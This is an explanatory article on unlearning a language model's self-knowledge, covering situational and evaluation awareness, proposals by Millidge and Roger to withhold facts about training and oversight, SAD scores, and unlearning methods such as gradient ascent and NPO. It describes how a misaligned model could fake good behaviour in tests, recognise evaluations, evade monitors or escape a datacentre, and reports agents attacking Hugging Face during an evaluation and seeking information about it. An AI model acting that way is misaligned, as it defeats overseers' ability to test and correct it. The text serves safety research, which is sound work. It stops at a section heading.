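# Machine unlearning of a language model's self-knowledge, and how such knowledge returns

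## Self-knowledge in language models and the idea of unlearning it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, without retraining it from scratch. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European Union's "right to be forgotten" let people ask a company to delete their data, which is easy with a database but very hard with a neural network that has already learned from that data (Liu, 2024, *Machine Unlearning in 2024*). Researchers have since tried to make models unlearn copyrighted books, toxic text and hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

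A newer proposal is to unlearn a model's self-knowledge, meaning what it knows about itself, such as that it is a language model, who developed it, how they trained it and how they test it. The motive is mostly safety, since a model that knows how its developers test it could pass their tests without being safe. No published experiment seems to have unlearned self-knowledge. Existing findings about unlearning come from erasing other facts, and how well they apply to self-knowledge is an open question.

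### Weights, training and context

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers inside it. Current models have billions of them. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights like a row in a table, and this causes most of the difficulty with unlearning.

Developers train a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they feed it a large and varied collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, says this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. The philosophical paper *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a base model may respond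 to a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in its training data.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of curated dialogues where an assistant answers a user well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. "Fine-tuning" also means any extra training of a finished model on a narrower dataset, by its developer or anyone else who has the weights.

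Context is the text a model receives as input. It includes the user's messages and often a system prompt, instructions that the developer or the operator of a product places before the conversation. Context influences the answer without changing the weights, so editing the weights cannot remove information that the context supplies.

### What a model can know about itself

A model's most basic self-knowledge is that it is a language model, along with what follows from that. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question from an earlier dataset that asks a model which plan for persuading someone is more practical for it, giving thoughtful replies or using its charm, wit and beauty. Other facts concern how the model was trained (that RLHF shaped its answers, say), which company developed it, how it is tested (such as which benchmarks the testers run or whether a second model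 scores the answers), and how it is deployed (for instance, whether it is serving the public through a chat window). TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a web page that tracks this capability across models, also counts the location of the servers and who has administrative access to them. Saying that a model "knows" any of this means that its answers and actions fit the fact, and doesn't imply that it is conscious.

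Situational awareness is more than a stock of such facts. It is self-knowledge together with the ability to recognise one's present circumstances and act on both. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave a strict definition, on which a situationally aware model

- knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it,
- can recognise which of those stages it is in, and
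- holds this as self-locating knowledge, that is, as knowledge about itself.

They explain the last condition with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He now knows this about Brad Pitt, but he won't act on it until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the article. Likewise, a model could have learned the whole literature on safety testing and make no use of it in a test, because it doesn't connect "such models" with itself. Anyone who wants to make a model unlearn self-knowledge therefore has to decide whether to remove its knowledge of the literature or its ability to connect that knowledge to itself.

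Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. It is the part of situational awareness that most concerns safety testers.

### Four routes into the model

**Documents in pretraining.** The web is full of papers, code, encyclopaedia articles and social media posts about how companies build and examine language models. Developers publish some of this material themselves. For example, Anthropic (2026) published a system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that covers its tests for reward hacking, sabotage and evaluation awareness, and later models can encounter such a document in their training data. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word of human documents, not for being accurate about itself. Berglund and colleagues thought that base models of GPT-3's level had at best weak situational awareness, but found it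 plausible that larger ones would come to represent what kind of model they are and who made them, as part of a more detailed picture of the world.

In post-training, the developer teaches the model to speak as an assistant with a name and a maker. *Who Put the I in AI?* argues that the thing that talks to the user is constructed in this phase, and stresses that nobody consults the model's internal states to do it. On this view, "I am an AI assistant" is a trained answer like any other. RLHF rewards the model for accurate statements about itself, but Berglund and colleagues doubted that it adds much new knowledge, since fine-tuning data are a tiny share of all training data. They also suggested that self-knowledge from this source may be easier to control than self-knowledge that emerges in pretraining.

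A system prompt can tell the model what it is. The test code in Inspect Evals' *SAD*, a public implementation of the dataset described below, includes several system prompts. One gives no information about the model's situation, another adds a reminder that it is a large language model, and for some tasks a longer one explains how developers build such models or what the models can do.

A model can also infer its circumstances from cues. For example, a coding task with a tidy specification suggests a benchmark, while a rambling complaint about a broken spreadsheet suggests a real customer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had twelve models judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. Its main score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The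 newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored 0.89, 0.87 and 0.83, and each was the highest scorer in its family (the oldest Anthropic model tested scored 0.76). These scores are only indirect evidence of evaluation awareness, because judging a transcript is different from noticing a test while taking it. Some models also change their behaviour once they can tell the two settings apart, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert report. Because inference needs no stored fact about any particular test, a model can also use it to regain knowledge that unlearning has removed.

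### Acting on a description met only in training

Knowledge gained through pretraining may not change how a model behaves. A model might be able to recite a paper about a safety test and still behave no differently when it takes that test. Berglund and colleagues studied this gap by inventing seven chatbots, each with its own habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies with a country's calling code, and Albatross gets every answer wrong. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then prompted the model with a chatbot's name and an ordinary question, and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The ability to apply the descriptions in this way is called out-of-context reasoning because the relevant text is in the training data but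 not in the prompt.

GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) failed when it was fine-tuned on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. It scored at most 6%, against 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. Accuracy rose to 17% when they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases of each description. Paraphrasing only a tenth of the descriptions was enough to raise accuracy above its level before fine-tuning. Adding examples of other chatbots at work also helped, but only when combined with paraphrases.

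Accuracy also increased with model size in both families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them. A test of recall can therefore make a small model and a large one look alike even though the large one is much better at using what it has stored.

In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". One set of documents said that the company Latent made Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the model had to combine these facts. The best overall score was 9%, though GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one prompt. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answers agreed with it 92% of the time. This result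 matters because much of what the web says about AI systems is out of date or wrong.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for positive sentiment and a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 training steps, models that had earlier trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote 88% of their replies in German and earned about 9.2 on average. Control models, whose fine-tuning data differed by less than a tenth, never found the bonus, and their reward stayed below 1.

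These are toy experiments on models several generations old. The accuracies are low, and the tasks, such as answering in German, were already familiar to the models from pretraining. The experiments still show that a description seen only in training can change what a model does, even when nothing in the prompt repeats it. The role of paraphrase complicates unlearning, because facts about language models appear online in many wordings, and a method that removes one wording may leave the others in place.

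### Measuring self-knowledge

The standard test of a model's self-knowledge is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues built in 2024. It has over 12,000 questions in 16 tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* lists seven categories: facts, introspection, stages, self-recognition, anti-imitation, influence and id-leverage. An introspection question may ask how many tokens a string of rare words contains, or which word the model would have produced first in reply to an earlier prompt. Self-recognition questions ask which of two texts the model wrote. A stages question shows a passage and asks at which stage the model most likely encountered it: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, testing or deployment.

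Most published comparisons use a shorter form, SAD-mini, with five multiple-choice tasks and 2,904 questions. The score is the share of correct answers, except that an answer in an unusable format gets the expected score of a random guess. Inspect Evals reran Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, with a reminder in the prompt that it was a language model. It got 95% on questions about itself that a human would answer differently, and 86% on facts about language models. It did much worse at identifying its situation, with 47% on the four-way stages task, where guessing gets 25%, and 52%, about chance, on the task about whether its answers were under oversight.

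Scores have risen since. The highest on TakeOverBench is 85%, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro follows with 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview with 75%. GPT-4 in its June 2023 version has 61%, and the small chat version of Llama 2 comes last with 39%. The rise is uneven, since DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, has only 56%. The list contains no model released after November 2025, so about a year of frontier systems is missing. TakeOverBench is a project of two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, though it points to the dataset's own site for verification. The largest Llama 2 scored 50% as a base model and 51% after post-training as a chat model, which suggests that SAD-mini largely measures knowledge from pretraining, or guessing.

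Other tests use the same terms for different things, so their results need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues reused SAD's stages and self-recognition tasks in a broader benchmark, on which 18 models scored between 45.8 and 66.1 out of 100. The benchmark also counts causal inference and planning as "situational awareness", so its total scores are a poor measure of self-knowledge. Its comparison with 36 people is more relevant, because the only skill at which the median model beat the human groups was judging which stage it was in.

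The wording of the question can also change the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 0.89 when asked about the origin of certain benchmark transcripts, but 0.05 or less when asked about the motivation behind the same ones. A tester who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that the model noticed nothing.

### Unlearning in plain terms

Unlearning aims at a model that behaves like a reference model, one that never trained on the material to be forgotten. The sure way to get such a model is exact unlearning, which means training again without that material. Its attraction is that the procedure itself proves the material has no influence on the new model. Liu describes a variant that takes less compute, in which the developer splits the data into portions, trains one model on each and combines their answers, so that a deletion means retraining only one of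 them. For a large language model, either method takes a lot of compute, and finding everything to remove is a large job in itself. For self-knowledge, that could mean every passage about language models in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Approximate unlearning edits the finished model, typically by fine-tuning it further to make certain answers less likely while trying to preserve its other behaviour. This takes little compute but doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed. The target behaviour is also often unclear. Liu asks how a model should describe Joe Biden once it has forgotten that he is a politician. Similarly, it is unclear how a model should describe itself after forgetting that it is a language model. The obvious wrong answer is that it is a person, since people wrote most of its training data.

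Liu expects more fundamental facts to be harder to unlearn because they have more connections to other knowledge. For example, a rare local news item should be easier to unlearn than the name of the US president, which should be easier than the fact that the sun rises every day. By the same reasoning, though nobody has tested it for self-knowledge, a model should unlearn the name of one test suite more easily than the fact that it is a language model, because nearly every answer it gives in an assistant's voice depends on that fact.

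An edited model may stop giving an answer because the knowledge is hidden, meaning it is still in the weights but no longer shows in answers, or because it has been removed, meaning nobody can recover it from the weights. As an extreme case of hiding, Liu notes that a capable model will pretend to have forgotten something if the prompt tells it to, and that this works best for things it knows well. This fails for self-knowledge, because an instruction to act as if it were not a language model reveals that it is one. Approximate unlearning can also leave the knowledge hidden, and this is harder to detect, because a model that has only learned to deny being a language model will give the same answer as one that has lost the knowledge.

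## Which facts the proposals would remove, and why

Researchers have proposed removing self-knowledge because they worry about misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned model that understood its situation could behave well while its developers were watching and pursue its own goals later. Two researchers have listed the facts they would prefer such a model not to know. In 2023, Beren Millidge argued that developers should leave these facts out of the training data. In 2024, Fabien Roger argued for removing them from the weights, by unlearning or any other method that works.

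### Millidge's list

Millidge began with a model that behaves as its training rewards so that training won't change its hidden goals. To keep this up, he thought, the model would need to know

- that it is part of a model in training, and what that means,
- how training adjusts its weights,
- something about its architecture, the design of its network,
- that deployment will probably come and will leave it much freer than training does, and
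- what its overseers encourage and watch for.

To deceive its developers in a test, a model would also need to know that its goals differ from theirs and that they would probably shut it down if they found out. It would have to realise that it is almost certainly in training or a test, know what good behaviour looks like there, and recognise real deployment when it comes. If the developers use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, it would need a rough idea of how these work. Millidge thought the model would need almost perfect knowledge of all this, because it gets only one chance.

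Leaving documents out of training would affect a model's knowledge of some of these facts much more than others. Research papers explain how training works and what interpretability tools can do, so a model that never trained on them would know less about both. But a model can't learn from a document that its current conversation is a test, or that its own goals differ from its developers' goals. It has to infer that it is being tested, and documents about testing only make that inference easier.

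Millidge wanted to leave out documents about how models work inside and about alignment research, work on giving models the goals their developers intend. His crudest version drops all of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where researchers discuss AI safety, along with similar sites and the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. He estimated that dropping the two forums and the papers would remove about 80% of the relevant material, but gave no supporting count. He allowed that a finer filter was possible, but preferred to remove too much because some documents would slip through anyway. Ideally developers would agree on this together, though one company could do it alone. Some authors already add a canary string to their posts, a marker for pages that developers should leave out of training, but Millidge thought this left too much to individual authors.

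One of the four objections Millidge answered is that developers want models to help with alignment research, and those models need to know the field. He would train the model without that material, screen it for safety, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research under close monitoring. He would withhold some information even from these models, such as the exact protocols for testing models.

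Another objection is that training on machine-learning papers may improve a model's general reasoning, as training on computer code seems to. He doubted that the loss in reasoning would be large, at least from removing the forums, because they supply so little of the training text. If it proved too large, he suggested training on plausible but subtly wrong alignment documents instead, which would also mislead a misaligned model. He was least sympathetic to the complaint that developers are running out of good text, since they already discard pornographic and copyrighted material, largely to avoid legal trouble.

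The last objection is that a superintelligent model could infer whatever the filter had removed. Millidge agreed that it might, but nobody knew, and he thought removal was easy enough to be worth trying.

### Roger's split between facts

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger asked for methods that remove facts so that fine-tuning cannot bring them back. This standard is stricter than that of most work on unlearning, and none of the methods he had tested with Aghyad Deeb came near to meeting it. He then asked which facts would be worth removing if a good method existed, and sorted them by how hard they would be for a model to rediscover.

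Some facts are very hard to recover by reasoning. Roger's examples are virology and most facts about the model's situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it and the laboratory's geopolitical position. Removing these facts should help even against a model that is very good at reasoning without writing it down.

A model could probably work out other facts given enough time. Roger included in this group everything about how a misaligned AI could gain power, including the idea that it might fake good behaviour to avoid correction. He also listed known software vulnerabilities, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). He expected removal to help with these as long as developers at least monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model that has to reinvent the idea of faking good behaviour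 would probably do some of that reasoning in its chain of thought.

Much of Roger's list isn't self-knowledge, but his split is useful for sorting the self-knowledge on Millidge's list. A model could not deduce which tests a company runs or which monitoring tools the company has bought, but it could deduce that developers who dislike its goals will try to change them. The fact that it is a language model is the easiest to recover, since a system prompt often states it.

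Roger gave three examples of how ignorance would hinder an AI takeover. A model that knows no biology can't credibly threaten people with a bioweapon. A model trying to hack its way out of a datacentre would struggle if 90% of the vulnerabilities it knew were fake, because trying a fake one would probably expose it. And planning is hard for a model that has read no descriptions of takeovers and doesn't know what people outside the laboratory are doing or which countermeasures exist. It might not even know which of its thoughts humans can read.

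He also said that removal can't stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, as when the skills that help a student with a hacking exercise help a criminal. It also can't stop a model from rediscovering a removed fact or reading it in its context, and he expected this second limitation to grow as models improve. He therefore thought removal would help during the period when AI first becomes both very dangerous and very useful, but would not reduce the risk from radically superintelligent systems.

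### The argument step by step

Millidge and Roger rely on much the same argument:

1. A misaligned model that wants to act against its developers without getting caught needs certain facts about itself and about them.
2. It learns most of these facts from its training data.
3. Developers can remove the facts without making the model much less useful.
4. A model without the facts has to guess, and will make mistakes, or has to find them out, which takes steps that a monitor may notice.
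5. Its plan is therefore more likely to fail, or easier to catch.

How much a model needs to know depends on its plan, and Millidge's "almost perfect knowledge" seems too strong a requirement. A model could behave well whenever it was unsure whether anyone was watching, which requires only the general idea that someone might be. Removing its knowledge of particular tests would not help a tester catch this model, because it would pass them anyway. But the model would get worse at recognising a good opportunity to misbehave, so it might wait longer or choose a bad moment.

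Models can behave harmfully without a hidden plan. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and observers have disagreed about whether the agents cared about being detected. Kyle O'Brien, of the AI safety organisation Geodesic Research, thought it plausible that they had tried to avoid detection but lacked the skill. If they didn't care, removing facts about oversight would have changed little.

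Berglund and colleagues used invented chatbots to show that a description seen only in training can change what a model does. Recent models also seem to reason about their own training. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (Cam Tice, 2026) cites two examples. The evaluation organisation Apollo reported that the model GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions could affect its future behaviour through training. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, strengthens some behaviours. A model is unlikely to be able to describe GRPO in detail without having read about it, so this kind of knowledge very probably comes from documents. But a model's suspicion that a particular task is a test can come from the task itself.

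Millidge's 80% was a guess about the web of 2023, and the relevant material is probably more scattered now. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds some of its test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them look like ordinary use. A model trained on that article would learn something about how Anthropic disguises its tests, and a filter aimed at forums and research papers would miss it. O'Brien notes that, without filtering, future models will also train on detailed post-mortems of the Hugging Face attack, though he finds it unclear how much these would help a misaligned model.

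*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that drops whole documents also discards good text. Unlearning after training doesn't avoid this problem, since someone still has to decide which passages the model should forget.

A monitor can notice a model working out a missing fact only if the model writes its reasoning down. Berglund and colleagues' models applied facts from training without any written reasoning, although with low accuracy. A model with tools can also search for the missing fact. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident became so focused on solving the evaluation that they tried to get information about the evaluation itself. Such an attempt is much easier to notice than recall from memory, but it can do damage before anyone notices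 it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment failures are easier to catch in a model without self-knowledge. Tice expects that removing this knowledge would make it less useful for a model to reason about the test behind a task, and would help developers catch alignment failures in the short term. He says that his case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and that the experiments are still under way.

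### Work that needs the knowledge

*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay*, a short 2026 post, argues that developers will not want ignorant models because a model works better the more it knows about its surroundings. This is why programmers give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a whole project along with its history. The post concludes that in most real uses the incentives "overwhelmingly push" towards giving a model as much context as possible. It makes exceptions for evaluations and a few real tasks, such as blind reviews, where somebody wants to withhold information from the model. In those cases a developer could leave out context, supply false context, or alter the model's internal activations to make it less aware of being tested.

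This is a good argument about context, but it applies less to the situational facts on Roger's list, because a model can repair a customer's spreadsheet without knowing who runs the laboratory that built it. The conflict becomes serious when the task is AI development. The post's example of situational awareness is a model that knows it is editing the fine-tuning code for an internal deployment of Claude, and a developer can't hide that from the model and still have it do the job.

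Safety researchers depend on such models too. O'Brien describes using Anthropic's Fable to plan his experiments and manage and monitor the training runs. A model that had never trained on machine-learning papers would be much worse at this, so the drawbacks of Millidge's crude version are probably much greater now than when he called them small.

Roger's answer was to make exceptions. Models doing conceptual alignment research would keep their knowledge of how an AI might deceive its developers, and models working on cybersecurity would keep their knowledge of vulnerabilities. A developer could train one model and derive variants from it that know different things. With data filtering, the developer would start from a minimal model and add knowledge where needed. This resembles Millidge's plan to screen first and teach alignment research afterwards.

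A weakness of both plans is that the variants that keep the knowledge would work on safeguards and on training other models, where a misaligned model could do the most harm. Screening the model before it has the knowledge gives only limited reassurance, since a model that passed its tests because it did not know how to cheat may behave differently once fine-tuning has taught it how. The close monitoring of fine-tuning that Millidge proposes would have to detect that change.

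Tice suggests a narrower proposal that would reduce a model's usefulness less. Developers would filter out information about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms, and only for potentially dangerous models. Few users need a model to know which system monitors it, and a model can know a lot about machine learning in general without knowing that. Millidge would withhold roughly the same facts from his alignment helpers. Of the proposals, this one seems to offer the most benefit relative to the knowledge it removes.

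Ignorance could also cause harm. A model that has never read about reward hacking (earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task) may not recognise it when its training happens to reward such behaviour. A model that knows nothing about misalignment would give poor advice to a government official who asked about it. How large these effects would be for self-knowledge is unknown.

Most of the drawbacks disappear if nobody deploys the edited model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, suggest that unlearning a model's knowledge of its own situation could help diagnose patterns of misbehaviour as well as prevent them. Presumably a developer would remove the knowledge from a copy and compare it with the original. If the copy misbehaved where the original did not, the original's good behaviour may have depended on knowing that it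 was under observation. But the same paper stresses that unlearning can disturb other knowledge in ways that are hard to predict, so the copy might misbehave simply because the editing had damaged it.

### Inferring what is missing

The objection that a capable model would infer the missing facts has become more pressing since Millidge answered it. When O'Brien welcomed results showing that data filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of models, one reader replied that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very smart. The reader argued that anyone who knows chemistry could think of explosives. Similarly, a model that knows how companies test their products could conclude that AI companies test their models.

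Roger's split weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A model can derive the general idea of a test but not the details of a particular company's tests. Inference would therefore restore the general idea first, and that is all the cautious model described above needs to behave well whenever it might be observed. Removal does more against a bolder plan that depends on details, such as evading a particular monitor.

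The evidence is mixed, and it comes from subjects other than self-knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn that a model which has unlearned a chemical synthesis route may rebuild it from harmless knowledge it kept. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering became more effective as models grew, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than a frontier model.

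The gap left by removal may itself be a clue. Under Roger's post, a commenter imagined cutting every fact about Harry Potter out of a model with a "magical scalpel", and said they would not be surprised if this left a hole of exactly the right shape, so that a little further training restored the facts. Roger answered that such a hole should worry a developer, since a misaligned model might also notice it and use it to answer questions about Harry Potter when it wanted to. He added that replacing every fact with its opposite would be no better, because anybody who spotted the pattern could swap the answers back. A model that knew about every kind of software except language models might notice a similar gap.

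Both men considered using false facts, which could make inference less reliable. This works only if the model can't tell which facts are false. Since Berglund and colleagues' models learned to favour the more reliable of two sources, developers would have to make their false documents look as trustworthy as the real ones. The simplest version of this approach failed in Deeb and Roger's tests. Roger also listed ethical problems. Users might receive the fabrications as fact, and a laboratory that lies to its models might find it harder to convince them that it will keep its promises, such as a promise of payment.

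A model does not need to infer a removed fact if it can read it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when it appeared in their context. The facts that Roger considered hardest to rediscover, such as who runs a laboratory, are among the easiest to find with a web search. Removing them from a model with internet access therefore helps only if the developer also restricts or monitors what it looks up. Roger accepted that developers would need monitoring or some other safeguard in this case.

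### Where developers and institutes stand

No large developer appears to have publicly endorsed removing self-knowledge or ruled it out, though several statements come close to endorsing it. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) calls unlearning a "largely unsolved" problem and encourages work on ambitious forms of it. The goal is a model that behaves almost exactly like one that never trained on the material, even after further fine-tuning meant to bring the knowledge out. However, the dangers it names are biological and cyber attacks. That year Anthropic also trained models from scratch on data with harmful information filtered out, but the information it removed was about weapons.

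The expert reports have a similar focus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some undesired capabilities and gives the example of filtering virology papers, but warns about cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends curating training data to limit what models know about creating cyber and biological attacks.

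Support for removing self-knowledge in particular comes mostly from individual researchers and small organisations. Barez and colleagues include researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, but their paper has many contributors and isn't institute policy, and it considers privacy the most workable use of unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), which presents a new unlearning method, repeats Roger's concern that models may learn about, and later subvert, the safeguards that control them.

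The closest thing to a trial comes from Geodesic Research and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. O'Brien and colleagues there trained models from scratch without information about subverting safeguards, and report that the models knew much less about the subject while keeping their general knowledge of machine learning. This was data filtering, so no knowledge had to be removed from a trained model. An earlier project that included O'Brien and Tice, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), had removed almost all discussion of AI from a small model's training data to see whether reading about misaligned AI makes a model misaligned. According to O'Brien, the filtering helped only modestly and adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more, so the team did not make filtering a central recommendation.

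Anthropic has acknowledged the problem that removal is meant to solve. According to Business Standard, the company says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may understand their testing and monitoring better than researchers believe, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of alignment and make researchers less confident that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring. The reported remedy is to make the tests more realistic, which leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

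## How unlearning methods work and what they need

A developer who wanted to make a model unlearn self-knowledge would have to use a method that researchers built for other facts. As of October 2026, searches found no experiments that unlearn a model's knowledge of its identity, developer or training, or its evaluation awareness. A commenter on *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, the post announcing Berglund and colleagues' work, asked whether machine unlearning could remove situational awareness.

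Some papers in the search results use the same words for other things. In *Where Identity Lives* (2026), "identity" refers to the identities of people whom a model that handles images and text has to forget. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), "self-knowledge" means a model's recognition of what it doesn't know.

The closest experiments concern evaluation awareness, and they change a model's behaviour without removing any knowledge. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) in evaluations. They then used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged, and the model behaved in tests as it would in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*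 (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-27B to stop mentioning in its reasoning that it recognised a test, but to put a marker in its final answer when it did. The model was made for trying out tools that detect unspoken awareness. It is also a warning for anyone trying to unlearn evaluation awareness, because a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them.

Most published unlearning results come from three benchmarks, and *OpenUnlearning* (2025) lists their contents. In TOFU, a model learns the answers to 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors by fine-tuning, then unlearns them. MUSE uses the same procedure with books and news articles. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which test what a model learned in pretraining. Self-knowledge is more like the WMDP material, since much of it comes from documents scattered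 through the pretraining data.

### The common starting point

Most methods need a forget set, $D_f$, and a retain set, $D_r$. They fine-tune the model to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the behaviour its trainer wants. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods and wrote their shared objective as

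$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell_f$ is the loss on the forget set, $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$. Each training step computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

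An example in either set is usually a prompt $x$ with a response $y$. The model assigns that response a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ordinary training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Below, $\mathbb{E}$ with a set beneath it means the average over that set.

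Unlearning takes little computation. Fan and colleagues ran each method for 125 steps, with four examples per step. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, needed between 20 minutes and an hour on a single graphics processor. But they needed about ten runs to find usable settings for each combination of model, method and dataset, and the results varied a lot between checkpoints of the same run. Writing the two sets and checking what the edited model can still do takes more work.

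### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

which is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, so lowering it makes the recorded answers less likely. It needs only the forget set.

This loss has no lowest value, so even after the probability of an answer has fallen to one in a million, training can still lower the loss by reducing the probability to one in a billion. The gradient also contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y|x)$, so the examples that the model has already forgotten have the strongest effect on the weights. As a result, training keeps distorting the model long after it has forgotten the answer.

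*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient ascent to a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. When asked what an invented author's parents did for a living, the model repeated the word "always" until it reached its output limit. The usual scores measure how closely an output matches the erased answer, and they were all 0.00, which counts as perfect forgetting. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) gives an early example, in which a small model wrote "Harry" over and over after unlearning Harry Potter.

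Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The added term penalises the model for losing the retain answers. This helps, but the gradient-ascent term is still unbounded below and tends to dominate the updates, so general performance suffers.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a loss that levels off. It compares the model with its original version through the ratio $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)$, where $\theta_0$ are the weights before unlearning:

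$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how soon the loss levels off. At the start $r$ is 1. As the erased answer becomes less likely, $r$ falls towards zero and so does the loss, which can go no lower. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks along with $r$, so examples gradually stop affecting training as the model forgets them. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent, as Lizzo and Heck (2026) point out in *Unlearning in LLMs*. Fan and colleagues used values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and each of the 30 tokens in an answer has become half as likely as before, $r$ is about a billionth, but the weight is still 0.22.

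Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers with no preferred ones. It needs the forget set and the original model's probabilities for it, and developers usually add a retain loss. The SimNPO variant drops the comparison with the original model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

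A typical failure is that the model still states the fact in other words. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when training makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely, often paraphrases of it. Li, Wang and their co-authors call this the squeezing effect. Their model had learned that an invented author writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability score for the erased answer dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." A model trained in this way not to say that a company developed it might say that its makers work there.

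NPO can also damage the model's ability to write. When Fan and colleagues asked an NPO-treated Llama 3 a question about viruses without offering answer options, it produced "@nate" several times in a row. When they offered four options, it chose a wrong one. NPO had lowered the model's scores for all four about equally, so the choice meant little, but the wrong answer would count as forgetting on a multiple-choice test.

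### Representation misdirection

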